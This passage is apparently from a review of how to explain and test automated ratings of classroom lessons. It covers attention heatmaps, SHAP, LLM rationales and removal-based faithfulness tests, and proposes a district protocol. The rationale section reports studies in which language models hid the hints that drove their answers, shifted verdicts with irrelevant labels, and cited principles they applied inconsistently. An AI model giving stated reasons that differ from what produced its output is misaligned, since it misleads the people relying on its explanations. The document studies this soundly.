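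On 561 pre-kindergarten sessions, the best version combined both sets of features and correlated at 0.48 with human scores. Individual raters, who had watched the video, correlated at 0.55 with the average of the other raters. Counting questions alone gave a correlation of 0.26. On 172 toddler sessions, the best version correlated at 0.39, close to the raters' 0.37.

The system was much worse at judging single utterances. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch, both trained in CLASS, independently labelled 100 of them. Their labels correlated with each other at 0.75, but the marginal scores from the Llama 2 version correlated with the average of their labels at only 0.35. Llama 2 credited the one-word utterance "Yes" with all eleven behaviours, apparently because it mistook the wording of the query for the utterance it was supposed to judge. In the word-count version, "What are we talking about this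 week?" scored well mainly because it contains "we", which had a coefficient of 0.053, compared with 0.005 for the question mark. This explains the score accurately, but a teacher who acted on it would just say "we" more often.

Some coefficients are also negative, although raters following the CLASS manual should look only for positive evidence. Forbidding negative coefficients lowered the best correlation from 0.48 to 0.43 for pre-kindergarten and from 0.39 to 0.37 for toddlers, which seems a small loss for a closer match to the rubric. Adding up evidence suits CLASS but is less suited to the Global Teaching InSights rating for Questioning, which depends on the proportions of different kinds of questions.

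Pathologists face a similar problem, since one diagnosis covers a slide that software divides into thousands of small patches. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, keep the neural network but change the order of its last steps. Ordinary pooling attention averages the patch vectors and passes the result through a final network g. Additive pooling passes each weighted vector through g and then adds up the outputs:

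Ordinary: score = g(Σ aᵢhᵢ)

Additive: score = Σ g(aᵢhᵢ)

Each patch then has an exact contribution, positive or negative, to each possible diagnosis. The same change would give Hou and colleagues' scorer a separate signed heatmap for Nature of Discourse, Questioning and Explanations, but it would not undo the mixing in earlier layers.

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly. Rudin reasons that a separate explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the person who relies on it cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features.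 Lundberg and Lee agree that a simple model is its own best explanation, but they developed SHAP because the most accurate models for large datasets are often complex.

The accuracy objection is stronger for transcripts than in Rudin's strongest cases, where the data are tables of meaningful features. But there is little evidence for it from classrooms. When Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch fine-tuned Llama 2 on whole transcripts, it usually predicted the median score, though newer models might well do better.

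The other objection is that a system that judges each utterance alone can't tell whether "Why?" probes a student's idea or merely fills a pause. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch tested this by giving Llama 2 the preceding and following utterances as well. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.37 for toddlers and fell from 0.42 to 0.39 for pre-kindergarten, so ignoring nearby context appears to do little harm on these data. A more serious limitation is that a teacher can see that Llama 2 answered "yes" and how many points this was worth, but not why it answered "yes".

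### Reasons written by a language model

When a large language model (LLM) gives the rating, a school can ask it to explain why. An LLM rationale takes one request, needs no access to the model's weights and is written in ordinary language. It can also include things that a heatmap cannot show, such as the absence of any question that called for analysis. However, the model generates the reasons as text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the score.

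Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often followed a hidden hint to an answer and left it out of their stated reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites this work and a later study that found the same in reasoning models. The omissions can be selective. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in tests on 445 logic puzzles, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

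Tapwal and colleagues studied models that judged which of two summaries was better, a task closer to rating lessons. They changed only the summaries' labels, for example by swapping the labels that identified which summary came from a language model or by adding a meaningless badge. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels. A lesson rater might respond similarly to a school's name or a teacher's years of experience, and then write a rationale that mentions only the questions.

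The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people or dilemmas and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

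gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is one third. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But 5 to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

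These results make it hard to dismiss rationales as decoration. However, the cases had a handful of features and two possible answers, whereas a lesson has thousands of words and is rated on a scale. Bueno and colleagues found that sentences chosen by LLMs moved predictions less reliably than those chosen by SHAP, but they had told the LLMs that an expert gave the score, when a model had predicted it. The LLMs were therefore explaining a supposed expert's judgement, which is a different task from reporting their own reasons.

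A model may also write a separate rationale for each part of a rubric without having judged each part separately. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined 25 small open models as they scored English essays. For each criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary, it found the direction in the model's internal vectors that separated good essays from copies with only that criterion made worse. Pushing a model along the direction that matched an essay's weakness, such as the grammar direction for bad grammar, had only about 2% more effect than pushing it along another criterion's direction. The models seem to have relied largely on one overall impression, as human raters often do. None of the models had instruction training, so this may not hold for the ones that schools would use. If it does, separate rationales for Questioning and Explanations could both describe the same overall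 judgement.

A true reason may also be poor advice. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain decisions made by fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The model mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed the explanation would have been refused again. Of the explanations that fully stated at least one valid reason, 37% would have left the applicant in this position. In cases with several reasons, the strongest models gave explanations that could lead to a different decision 92 to 99% of the time. A teacher told that a 2 reflects "too many recall questions" could cut half of them and still get a 2, because the remaining questions never ask for an explanation. Asking the model to list every reason helped in these tests, and a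 school could easily add that request to its prompt.

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) measures how closely models' rationales for essay scores resemble those of human raters. This is useful for finding out why scores differ, but a close resemblance would show only that the model's reasons are plausible.

A designer can do more by making the model gather evidence before it scores. Tapwal and colleagues had the model write notes on each criterion with quoted evidence, then locked the notes and let it score only from them. This made verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to misleading labels. The Duolingo English Test goes further, according to Huang and colleagues, by letting a language model's ratings affect the total only through one narrow component of writing. A lesson scorer could combine the two approaches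 by collecting quotations for each behaviour in the rubric, rating each behaviour from its quotations alone and adding up the ratings. The teacher would then see all the evidence used for the score, but not why the model chose those quotations.

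## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

If an explanation correctly identifies the utterances a scorer relied on, removing those utterances should change the rating. Most tests of faithfulness build on this idea. They work for anything that ranks utterances, including attention weights, gradients, Shapley values and the quotations a language model picks out.

### Removing the top-ranked lines, or keeping only those

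DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that have since become the most widely used. Suppose a model gives its predicted category a probability p(x) when it reads the full text x, and r stands for the k parts of the text that an explanation ranks highest. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If an explanation is faithful, removing the parts of the input it highlights should lower the model's confidence, so comprehensiveness should be high. Sufficiency should be low, because the model should make nearly the same prediction from those parts alone.

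For a scorer, the predicted rating f(x) can replace the probability. Removing an utterance may raise or lower the rating, so the size of the change matters rather than its sign. The table shows these changes for the invented three-utterance segment, which has a predicted score of 4.06. After each removal, the remaining attention weights grow so that they still sum to one.

| Removed utterance | Its weight | Remaining weights | New score | Change |
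|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open your books at page 40." | 0.6 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 4.00 | −0.06 |
| "What is this formula called?" | 0.3 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 4.51 | +0.45 |
| "Why does that work?" | 0.1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 3.73 | −0.33 |

Attention ranks the instruction about books first, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.06 for k = 1. The ranking fails the test because putting either of the other lines first would have given at least five times that value.

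The sufficiency test gives the opposite result. Given only "Open your books at page 40.", the scorer predicts 4.10, which is 0.04 away from the original score. "What is this formula called?" alone gives 3.00, and "Why does that work?" alone gives 7.00. The instruction looks sufficient only because it contains almost no evidence, which leaves the scorer near its base score of 4. Sufficiency is therefore a poor test when a rating is close to the scorer's prediction for an uninformative text. Such ratings are common in classroom data. In the lessons that Bueno and colleagues used, 81% of the ratings for Quality of Feedback were between 3 and 5 on the seven-point scale.

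An explanation could also do well at one value of k and badly at others, for example by finding the most important line and ranking the rest at random. DeYoung and colleagues therefore used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and averaged the results. In a segment with 200 utterances, the equivalent for a rating would be:

average comprehensiveness = (1/5) Σₖ |f(x) − f(x without the top k)|, for k = 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100

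Bueno and colleagues adapted the deletion test to ratings from 1 to 7. They delete the ten top-ranked sentences one after another and record the change at each step:

Δᵢ = f(x without the top i − 1) − f(x without the top i)

The individual steps are worth reporting because opposite effects cancel in the total. In the invented segment, removing "What is this formula called?" and then "Why does that work?" gives steps of −0.45 and +0.41, which add up to only −0.04.

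DeYoung and colleagues compared attention with gradients and with LIME, a method that runs the model on many copies of a text with random words missing and fits a simple linear model to the results. These are the average comprehensiveness values for four of their seven datasets:

| Task | Average length in tokens | Random order | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against sources | 327 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
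| Judging film reviews | 774 | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| Answering yes/no questions from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| Finding the results of medical trials | 4,761 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 |

On the two longest kinds of text, which are about as long as a 16-minute transcript, ranking words by attention was hardly better than ranking them at random. Yet attention matched the passages marked by human annotators far more closely than the other methods did. On the medical trials, its agreement with the annotators was 0.506, compared with 0.014 for random scores. A reader would have found these heatmaps convincing, although deleting the highlighted words made almost no difference to the model's predictions. However, the models for these two tasks predicted poorly, and none of the methods found words whose deletion had much effect, so the result is only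 weak evidence about a scorer that works well.

### Controls

A change of 0.3 points after removing ten dark lines means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing other lines. A tester can draw these at random, but each random set should have the same number of words as the dark lines and the same split between teacher and students. Otherwise, removing the dark lines could change the score more simply because they contain more text. In a segment with 4,000 words and 200 utterances, the average utterance has 20 words. If the ten dark lines are explanations of 60 words each, removing them deletes 15% of the talk, while removing ten random utterances deletes about 5%. If removing the dark lines still changes the score more than removing the matched sets, the heatmap contains some information about the scorer, though a better ranking may exist. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only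 LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a related concern about methods that remove different amounts of information, and proposes a measure that corrects for it.

Another control is to check whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Heatmaps from plain gradients changed a great deal, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at certain points in the network, produced almost the same heatmaps however many layers were random. These heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

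Heatmaps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird when much of the network was random, but the signs of the attributions changed so much that their rank correlation with the originals fell to about zero. A viewer could easily have missed the change in signs. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. Integrated gradients still showed the shape of the object, so an analyst might have mistaken these heatmaps for explanations of a properly trained model.

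Randomising only the three final networks of Hou and colleagues' scorer would make the ratings meaningless but leave every raw attention weight, and therefore the heatmap, unchanged. A more informative test would also randomise the attention layers. If the same lines stayed dark, the shading would probably reflect the pretrained word vectors or the length of the utterances rather than anything the scorer had learned about teaching.

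A failure is more informative than a pass, because even heatmaps coloured at random, separately for each model, would pass. But failures also need careful interpretation, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. A transcript has many lines that a heatmap could highlight, so it is probably more like these images than like a photograph of a single object.

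Retraining the scorer from new random starting points, or seeds, tests stability, not faithfulness. Two trained scorers might reach the same rating from different lines, and two different heatmaps could then both be faithful. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can always be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Suppose two questions always occur together. One scorer may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A faithful ranking must put the questions in opposite orders for the two scorers, but a stable ranking must keep the same order. A ranking can be both only if it leaves the two questions unranked. A display could do this by giving the same shade to lines whose order changes from seed to seed.

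In all these tests, nobody knows in advance which lines the model used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting cues. They added made-up tokens to copies of real texts, labeled each copy according to its tokens, and trained a model on the originals and copies together. In one version, a single token determined the label. In others, the label depended on whether two tokens were both present, or on their order.

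They then checked that the model had learned the cue. On new texts with cues, the trained models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the originals were right half the time, as expected by chance. Performance on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points at most. The planted tokens must therefore have been what mattered, and a faithful method should rank them first. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue, as a range over nine combinations of dataset and cue:

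| Method | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 0.71–1.00 | 0.47–0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.66–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

No method was best for both kinds of model. Scores also depended on a method's settings. Integrated gradients scored as low as 0.10 on BERT with a different baseline and with probabilities as the output. Bastings and colleagues did not test attention weights, but a designer could run the same test on a heatmap. For example, the designer could insert "Time for the purple folder" into some training segments and give them a 4, and insert "Time for the green folder" into others and give them a 1. If the heatmap did not then shade the folder line darkest in new segments, the designer would have little reason to trust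 it on subtler evidence.

A method could find the planted line every time and still misjudge forty ordinary questions, because the planted line is a single, obvious cue, whereas the evidence for a Questioning rating is spread over the lesson. The test also requires a specially trained scorer, so it provides evidence about the method and the type of model rather than about the exact scorer that teachers will use.

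*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes the opposite control, which uses models that should not have learned to connect particular words or positions with a category. If an explanation method still gives certain words or positions more weight, the bias comes from the method. To check a heatmap that always darkens the opening minutes, researchers could train a scorer on segments with their utterances in random order.

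### Transcripts with holes

Removing the two most heavily weighted lines from the invented segment leaves "Why does that work?" with all the weight, and the score rises from 4.06 to 7.00. No observer would give the top rating to a lesson that consisted of one question. Yet the rise would count as a change of 2.94, and the attention ranking's comprehensiveness, averaged over k = 1 and k = 2, would be 1.50. Removing the lines in order of their individual effects would give only 0.25. The attention ranking does worse when one line is removed, so its higher average comes from the second removal, which leaves almost none of the transcript.

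The usual objection to removal tests is that the prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar, not because evidence is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, partly reject this, pointing out that for a particular trained model, the removal certainly caused the change. They are concerned instead that a model's response to inputs unlike its training data depends heavily on its random starting point and other training settings. An explanation may therefore reflect those factors when people expect it to show what the model learned from data.

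In one example, a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder token. The model never saw this token in training, so its prediction for the token is largely arbitrary, and every explanation depends on that prediction.

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts too, by adding a second copy of each text with the same label but 50 to 95% of its tokens missing. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. On one dataset, accuracy on incomplete texts was up to 22.9 points higher than with ordinary training. The added copies also lowered many comprehensiveness scores, in one case by 24 points. Part of the apparent success of explanations for ordinarily trained models therefore came from those models' unusual responses to missing tokens.

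The method of removing text also matters. For ordinary models, Hase and colleagues recommend replacing tokens with a placeholder or preventing the model from attending to them. Deleting the words or replacing their vectors with zeros often disturbed the models more. After the special training, the choice of method made little difference.

This training would suit a classroom scorer fairly well, with two reservations. Teachers must receive their ratings from the retrained scorer, because testing one model's explanations does not show that another's are faithful. Also, a transcript with 95% of its lines removed may no longer contain the evidence for its rating, so training the scorer to predict a 4 from ten remaining lines could encourage it to guess from the teacher's general style. Removing smaller shares, similar to those the tests will use, would be safer.

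In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed another solution, which is to remove the top-ranked inputs from all the training data, train a new model and measure how much its performance falls. The new model has then been trained on inputs with gaps. But, as Hase and colleagues note, this evaluates a large set of explanations at once rather than the explanation of one decision. It would also test a newly trained scorer, while a teacher wants to know about the one that rated the lesson.

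The objection has limits. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) observe in *Normalized AOPC* that a test of faithfulness can be valid even if the text makes no sense to people, because the test is about how the model handles the text. Removing one to ten utterances out of 200 also changes a transcript much less than the deletions in most of these experiments. Transcripts already contain inaudible gaps too, so results from small removals deserve more trust than results from large ones.

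### Tests that favour particular methods

A heatmap coloured by leave-one-out scores will always do well on some removal tests, because a word's leave-one-out score is the effect of removing that word. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove this for two measures, how often removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted category and the correlation between a word's attribution and the effect of removing it.

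Something similar holds for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah wrote a program that searches directly for the ranking with the best values. On sentences from film reviews, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, the best of the established methods, reached 0.682 and 0.033, while simple gradients reached 0.327 and 0.108. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the search produced odd rankings that exploit quirks of the model. Hase and colleagues found that trying many random selections and keeping the best one often beat established methods given the same number of runs. LIME lost to this random search in nine of ten comparisons on sufficiency.

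Some researchers check whether the attributions add up to the difference between the real prediction and a baseline prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to have this property, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, pass automatically, so the test favours them. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that flaws in the standard evaluations have led to unfair comparisons, and urges researchers to stop chasing better scores on them.

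This criticism is only a weak defense of attention heatmaps. Gradients do not work by removal either, yet they had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets in DeYoung and colleagues' experiments. Teachers' questions are also often about removal, such as whether the rating would have been different without a certain exchange. Removing the exchange and scoring the lesson again answers that question directly. But leave-one-out scores pass single-line removal tests by definition, so a designer who displays them needs a different test, such as removing groups of lines or planting a cue.

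Most removal tests also miss errors about the direction of an input's effect. Liu and colleagues compared their polarity test with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two other common measures, and found that none of those four reliably detected when an explanation labelled a harmful input as a supporting one. A display with separate colours for lines that raise and lower the rating therefore needs a test of the direction of each line's effect as well as its size.

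### Scores that do not compare across models

A comprehensiveness of 0.25 may be excellent for one model and poor for another. Edin and colleagues show this with two weighted sums of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first sum, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Both outputs are 1.0, and the weights explain each one perfectly. Removing the inputs one after another, starting with the largest weight, lowers the first output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second, the average is 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its formula relies on fewer inputs.

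A rating that depends on many questions will thus have lower comprehensiveness than one that depends on a single outburst, even if both explanations are perfect. Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for the same model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For short restaurant reviews, the highest possible value averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Normalising often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations, but rarely changed which method was best for a given model. A vendor comparing heatmaps with Shapley values on one scorer can therefore skip normalising, but it is needed when a district compares two vendors' scorers or a researcher compares scorers trained from different seeds.

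This takes considerable computation. Finding the limits exactly means trying every possible order. Edin and colleagues' approximation takes B × N² runs, where N is the number of inputs and B is a search setting that ranged from 5 to 1,000 in their experiments. With 200 utterances and B = 5, that is 200,000 runs for one segment. Grouping the utterances into ten episodes, as for Shapley values, would make the computation manageable. Once the scorer has rated each of the 1,024 subsets, a computer can find the exact limits over all 3,628,800 possible orders without running the scorer again.

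### Disagreement and proven limits

Neely and colleagues argue against testing a heatmap by checking whether it agrees with an established method such as SHAP. Without a known correct ranking of the inputs, agreement shows only that two rankings are similar. Several rankings may also be equally faithful summaries of the same model, particularly when many inputs each have a small effect. In their experiments, even two ways of approximating Shapley values agreed poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.28. If agreement were the standard, at most one of the methods they tested could be close to correct for transformers, and the test would not identify which one.

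Disagreement between methods still matters to the person reading the heatmap. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which one method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest, and a fourth gives it a middling one. A teacher who received four conflicting heatmaps of one lesson would reasonably ask what each one measures.

Mathematical results also limit what attributions can reveal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that treat each term of a model separately and whose attributions add up to the difference from a baseline. Suppose a scorer's rating depends on the number of questions that ask for a justification, and is 2.0 with none and 3.0 with four. With no such questions as the baseline, both methods credit the four questions with +1.0,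 whether a fifth would raise the rating to 3.2 or lower it to 2.8. A teacher therefore can't learn from the attribution whether asking another question would raise the rating.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if a class of models is flexible enough, it always contains two models that have the same attribution for an input but behave in opposite ways near the actual case. In the worst case, someone who sees only the attributions can't do better than random guessing at whether increasing an input would raise the output. This result does not apply to linear models, and a worst case need not be typical. But in tests on eight datasets of tables and images, SHAP and integrated gradients were also close to random guessing at predicting the effect of small changes. Simpler methods such as gradients did better on some of the tables, but not on the images.

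The theorem does not cover attention weights, because they add up to one rather than to a difference in ratings. This does not make them better explanations, since they don't show whether an input raised or lowered the rating. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant changes. If a teacher wants to know whether "What is this formula called?" would have been better as "Why does this formula work?", the system can substitute the second question and score the lesson again. The new score would only show how the model responds to the change, and a human observer might see no improvement.

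### A protocol for use before release

None of these works contains a complete procedure for classroom ratings. The protocol below combines their methods for a school district or vendor to use, and its numbers are examples rather than established standards.

The vendor would begin by writing down what the shading means as a testable claim, such as "Removing the ten darkest lines changes the predicted Questioning rating more than removing other lines of the same length." "These lines were important" is too vague to test. The claim should also set a tolerance for error, as in the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, and name the version of the scorer.

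The district could test 200 segments, each from a different teacher and none from the training data. If the heatmap passed in 80% of segments, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. With 30 segments from bilingual classrooms, the margin would be about 14 points, so the district may need to include extra lessons from smaller groups it cares about. It should also include enough segments at each predicted rating, because most ratings cluster in the middle. If the district keeps these lessons from the vendor until the test, the vendor cannot adjust the display to suit them.

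For each segment, the tester would remove the ten darkest utterances and compare the change in score with the changes from removing 100 random sets, matched for number of utterances, words and speakers. Removing each utterance separately and recording the change would give a strong baseline for judging the heatmap. With 200 utterances per segment, these two comparisons take about 300 runs per segment, or 60,000 across 200 segments, which is feasible for a small scorer. The tester should also compare the heatmap with a simple colouring that darkens the longest utterances.

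The district and vendor would agree on thresholds before seeing any results, for example:

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Ten darkest lines against random sets | A larger change than at least 95 of the 100 sets, in 80% of segments |
| Size of the change | At least 0.25 rating points in the median segment |
| Direction, if the display shows it | Correct for the top-ranked line in 90% of segments |
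| Scorer with all trained layers randomised | Average rank correlation with the original heatmap below 0.2 |
| Five scorers trained from different seeds | At least five of the ten darkest lines in common, on average for each pair |
| Planted line | Darkest in 95% of new segments that contain it |
| Relevance to the rubric | Trained raters accept at least 70% of the darkest lines |

A random colouring would meet the first threshold in only about 5% of segments, and two random selections of ten lines from 200 would have an average of 0.5 lines in common. Districts should set a higher standard if they use the ratings for evaluation than if they use them only for coaching.

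Evaluators should report results separately for each rating and each group of classrooms. Suppose a heatmap passes in 144 of the 160 segments with a predicted 2 or 3 but in only 16 of the 40 with a predicted 1 or 4. The overall rate is 80%, which meets the threshold, even though the heatmap fails in most segments with the lowest and highest ratings. The overall rate could also hide failures in lessons with poor sound or many English learners.

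Checking construct relevance requires at least two raters trained on the rubric. They see the ten darkest lines mixed with ten random ones, along with the surrounding talk, but without the shading or the predicted rating. They decide whether each line counts as evidence, either for or against a high rating. The random lines provide a baseline, since raters might accept half of any lesson's questions as relevant. The tester should also report how often the raters agree, because they may disagree about individual lines as much as about whole segments. If the heatmap passes the removal tests but highlights irrelevant lines, the problem lies in the scorer, and the district should withhold both the rating and the heatmap.

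Finally, the vendor needs a rule for withholding the heatmap. If it misses any threshold, the vendor should not show it to teachers and could test another method, such as leave-one-out scores, on fresh segments. If it fails only for certain ratings or classrooms, the vendor should withhold it for those. Even an approved heatmap will fail for some lessons, often because many lines support the same rating. In those cases, the system could leave the transcript uncoloured and tell the teacher that no small group of lines determined the rating. The vendor would need to repeat the tests after any change to the scorer, including routine retraining.

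## What tests on classroom scoring models have found

Bueno and colleagues ran a deletion test on real lessons, comparing SHAP values with sentences that language models picked as evidence. They did not test attention weights, although their scorers contain an attention layer. Their results are still relevant to heatmaps because they give an idea of how far any ten sentences can move a rating.

### Removing ten sentences from a lesson

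The group used the 6,005 NCTE segments with ratings for Quality of Feedback. They fine-tuned eight models (the base and large versions of BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa V3) on 4,775 segments and tested them on the remaining 1,230. Nine open language models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen families rated the same test segments without fine-tuning, using a prompt that included one example segment for each score.

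Each model then rated the test segments again as the group removed ten sentences, one after another. For the fine-tuned models, these were the sentences with the largest absolute SHAP values. Each language model chose its own ten by listing sentence numbers. As a control, the group also removed random sentences of matching length. The table gives results for six of the models, in points on the seven-point scale. A positive number means the average rating fell.

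| Model | Change per removal, chosen sentences | Change per removal, random sentences | Total after ten chosen sentences | Standard deviation of the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.0329 | 0.0082 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT base | 0.0219 | 0.0075 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | 0.0049 | −0.0064 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0388 | −0.0036 | 0.39 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0174 | −0.0076 | 0.17 | 1.60 |
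| Mistral Small | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

For BERT large, removing the ten sentences that SHAP ranked highest lowered the rating four times as much as removing random ones. SHAP's ranking of the ten also looks right, since the first removal lowered the rating by 0.080 and the tenth by 0.014. SHAP therefore found sentences that this scorer relied on. But the effect is small in practice, because a segment with the model's average rating of 4.14 would fall to 3.81, and a teacher who received whole numbers would see a 4 both times.

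DeBERTa V3 large had the lowest error of the fine-tuned models, and its ratings changed the least in response to the sentences selected using SHAP. Ten of these sentences lowered its average rating by 0.05, while ten random sentences raised it by 0.06. Based on these averages, a designer has no reason to prefer SHAP's sentences to random ones for this scorer.

Qwen3 235B had the largest total change, but its ratings also vary far more from lesson to lesson. Dividing each model's total change by the standard deviation of its ratings makes the comparison fairer. The result is 0.80 for BERT large, 0.78 for ALBERT base, 0.34 for Qwen3 235B, 0.31 for DeBERTa V3 large, 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 for Mistral Small.

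Without that adjustment, the two approaches give similar results, with an average change per removal of 0.018 over the eight fine-tuned models and 0.017 over the nine language models. They differ more clearly in which removals mattered most. The early removals had the largest effect with SHAP, whereas more than a third of the total change with Qwen3 235B came from removing the tenth sentence, which the model had ranked least important of its ten.

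SHAP and the language models mostly chose different sentences. The average Jaccard similarity between their selections (the number of sentences in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.085, which for two sets of ten is about 1.6 sentences in common. The average rank correlation between their orderings was 0.062, so a teacher who received both explanations of a lesson would find them nearly unrelated.

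### Effects that cancel

These averages may understate the effects. They keep the sign of each change, so increases and decreases offset each other, and the top ten can include both sentences that raised the rating and sentences that lowered it. If removing the top sentence lowered the rating by 0.3 in half the segments and raised it by 0.2 in the other half, the average change would be a drop of only 0.05, even though every rating moved by at least 0.2.

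The same problem affects the random control. Averaging the absolute changes would fix both, as would reporting the share of segments in which the chosen sentences had more effect than the random ones. Until someone does one of these, it is unclear whether SHAP failed on DeBERTa V3 large or found influential sentences with opposite effects.

### Exchanging explanations between models

Bueno and colleagues also removed the sentences chosen by one kind of model and had the other kind rate the rest. Removing the sentences that language models chose hardly changed the fine-tuned scorers' ratings. After ten such removals, BERT large's average rating fell by about 0.02, compared with 0.33 when SHAP chose the sentences and 0.08 when they were chosen at random. Part of this may be because a language model might well list both good and bad examples of feedback, so the effects of removing them would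 cancel out. Still, a school that rated lessons with BERT and asked a language model to explain the ratings would probably get a poor account of what BERT had used.

In the other direction, the effects were sometimes large. Removing the sentences SHAP selected for the fine-tuned models lowered Qwen3 235B's average rating by 1.28 to 1.44 points, while removing the sentences Qwen3 itself selected lowered it by 0.39. The group concludes that SHAP explanations transfer well between models.

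There are reasons to doubt this. Much of the shift tended to come with the first sentence, after which the ratings settled. Qwen3 235B's average rating started at only 2.80, so the removals would have brought the typical lesson down to about 1.4. The difference between an ordinary lesson and one with almost no useful feedback is probably more than a few sentences. Llama 3.1 8B also responded inconsistently. Its rating rose by 0.57 with one fine-tuned model's sentences and fell by 0.10 and 0.13 with those of the other two.

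A change in how the software prepared the transcripts could also produce a similar jump. The random control for Qwen3 235B shows no sign of one, so the change would have to be specific to the exchange between models. Repeating the exchange with random sentences would determine whether such a change caused the jump.

### Explaining a score that barely varies

A larger problem is that the fine-tuned scorers had learned very little about the ratings. DeBERTa V3 large, the best of the eight, had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as always guessing the median rating. On squared error, which penalises large mistakes more, it improved on a constant guess by only 3%, and four of the eight did worse than the constant guess.

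The fine-tuned models' scores stay near the middle of the scale, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.47, compared with 1.14 for the human ratings. If a model gives nearly every lesson about a 4, an explanation can only account for small departures from 4. A teacher whose feedback a human observer would have rated 2 might receive a 4.1, along with ten sentences that explain why the score was not 4.3. That explanation could be faithful to the model and still be useless for improving the teacher's feedback.

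The language models used more of the scale but were less accurate. Their average errors ranged from 1.02 to 1.98 points, so all nine did worse than guessing the same score every time. These were open models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But none of the models in this study combined a sound rating with a well-supported explanation.

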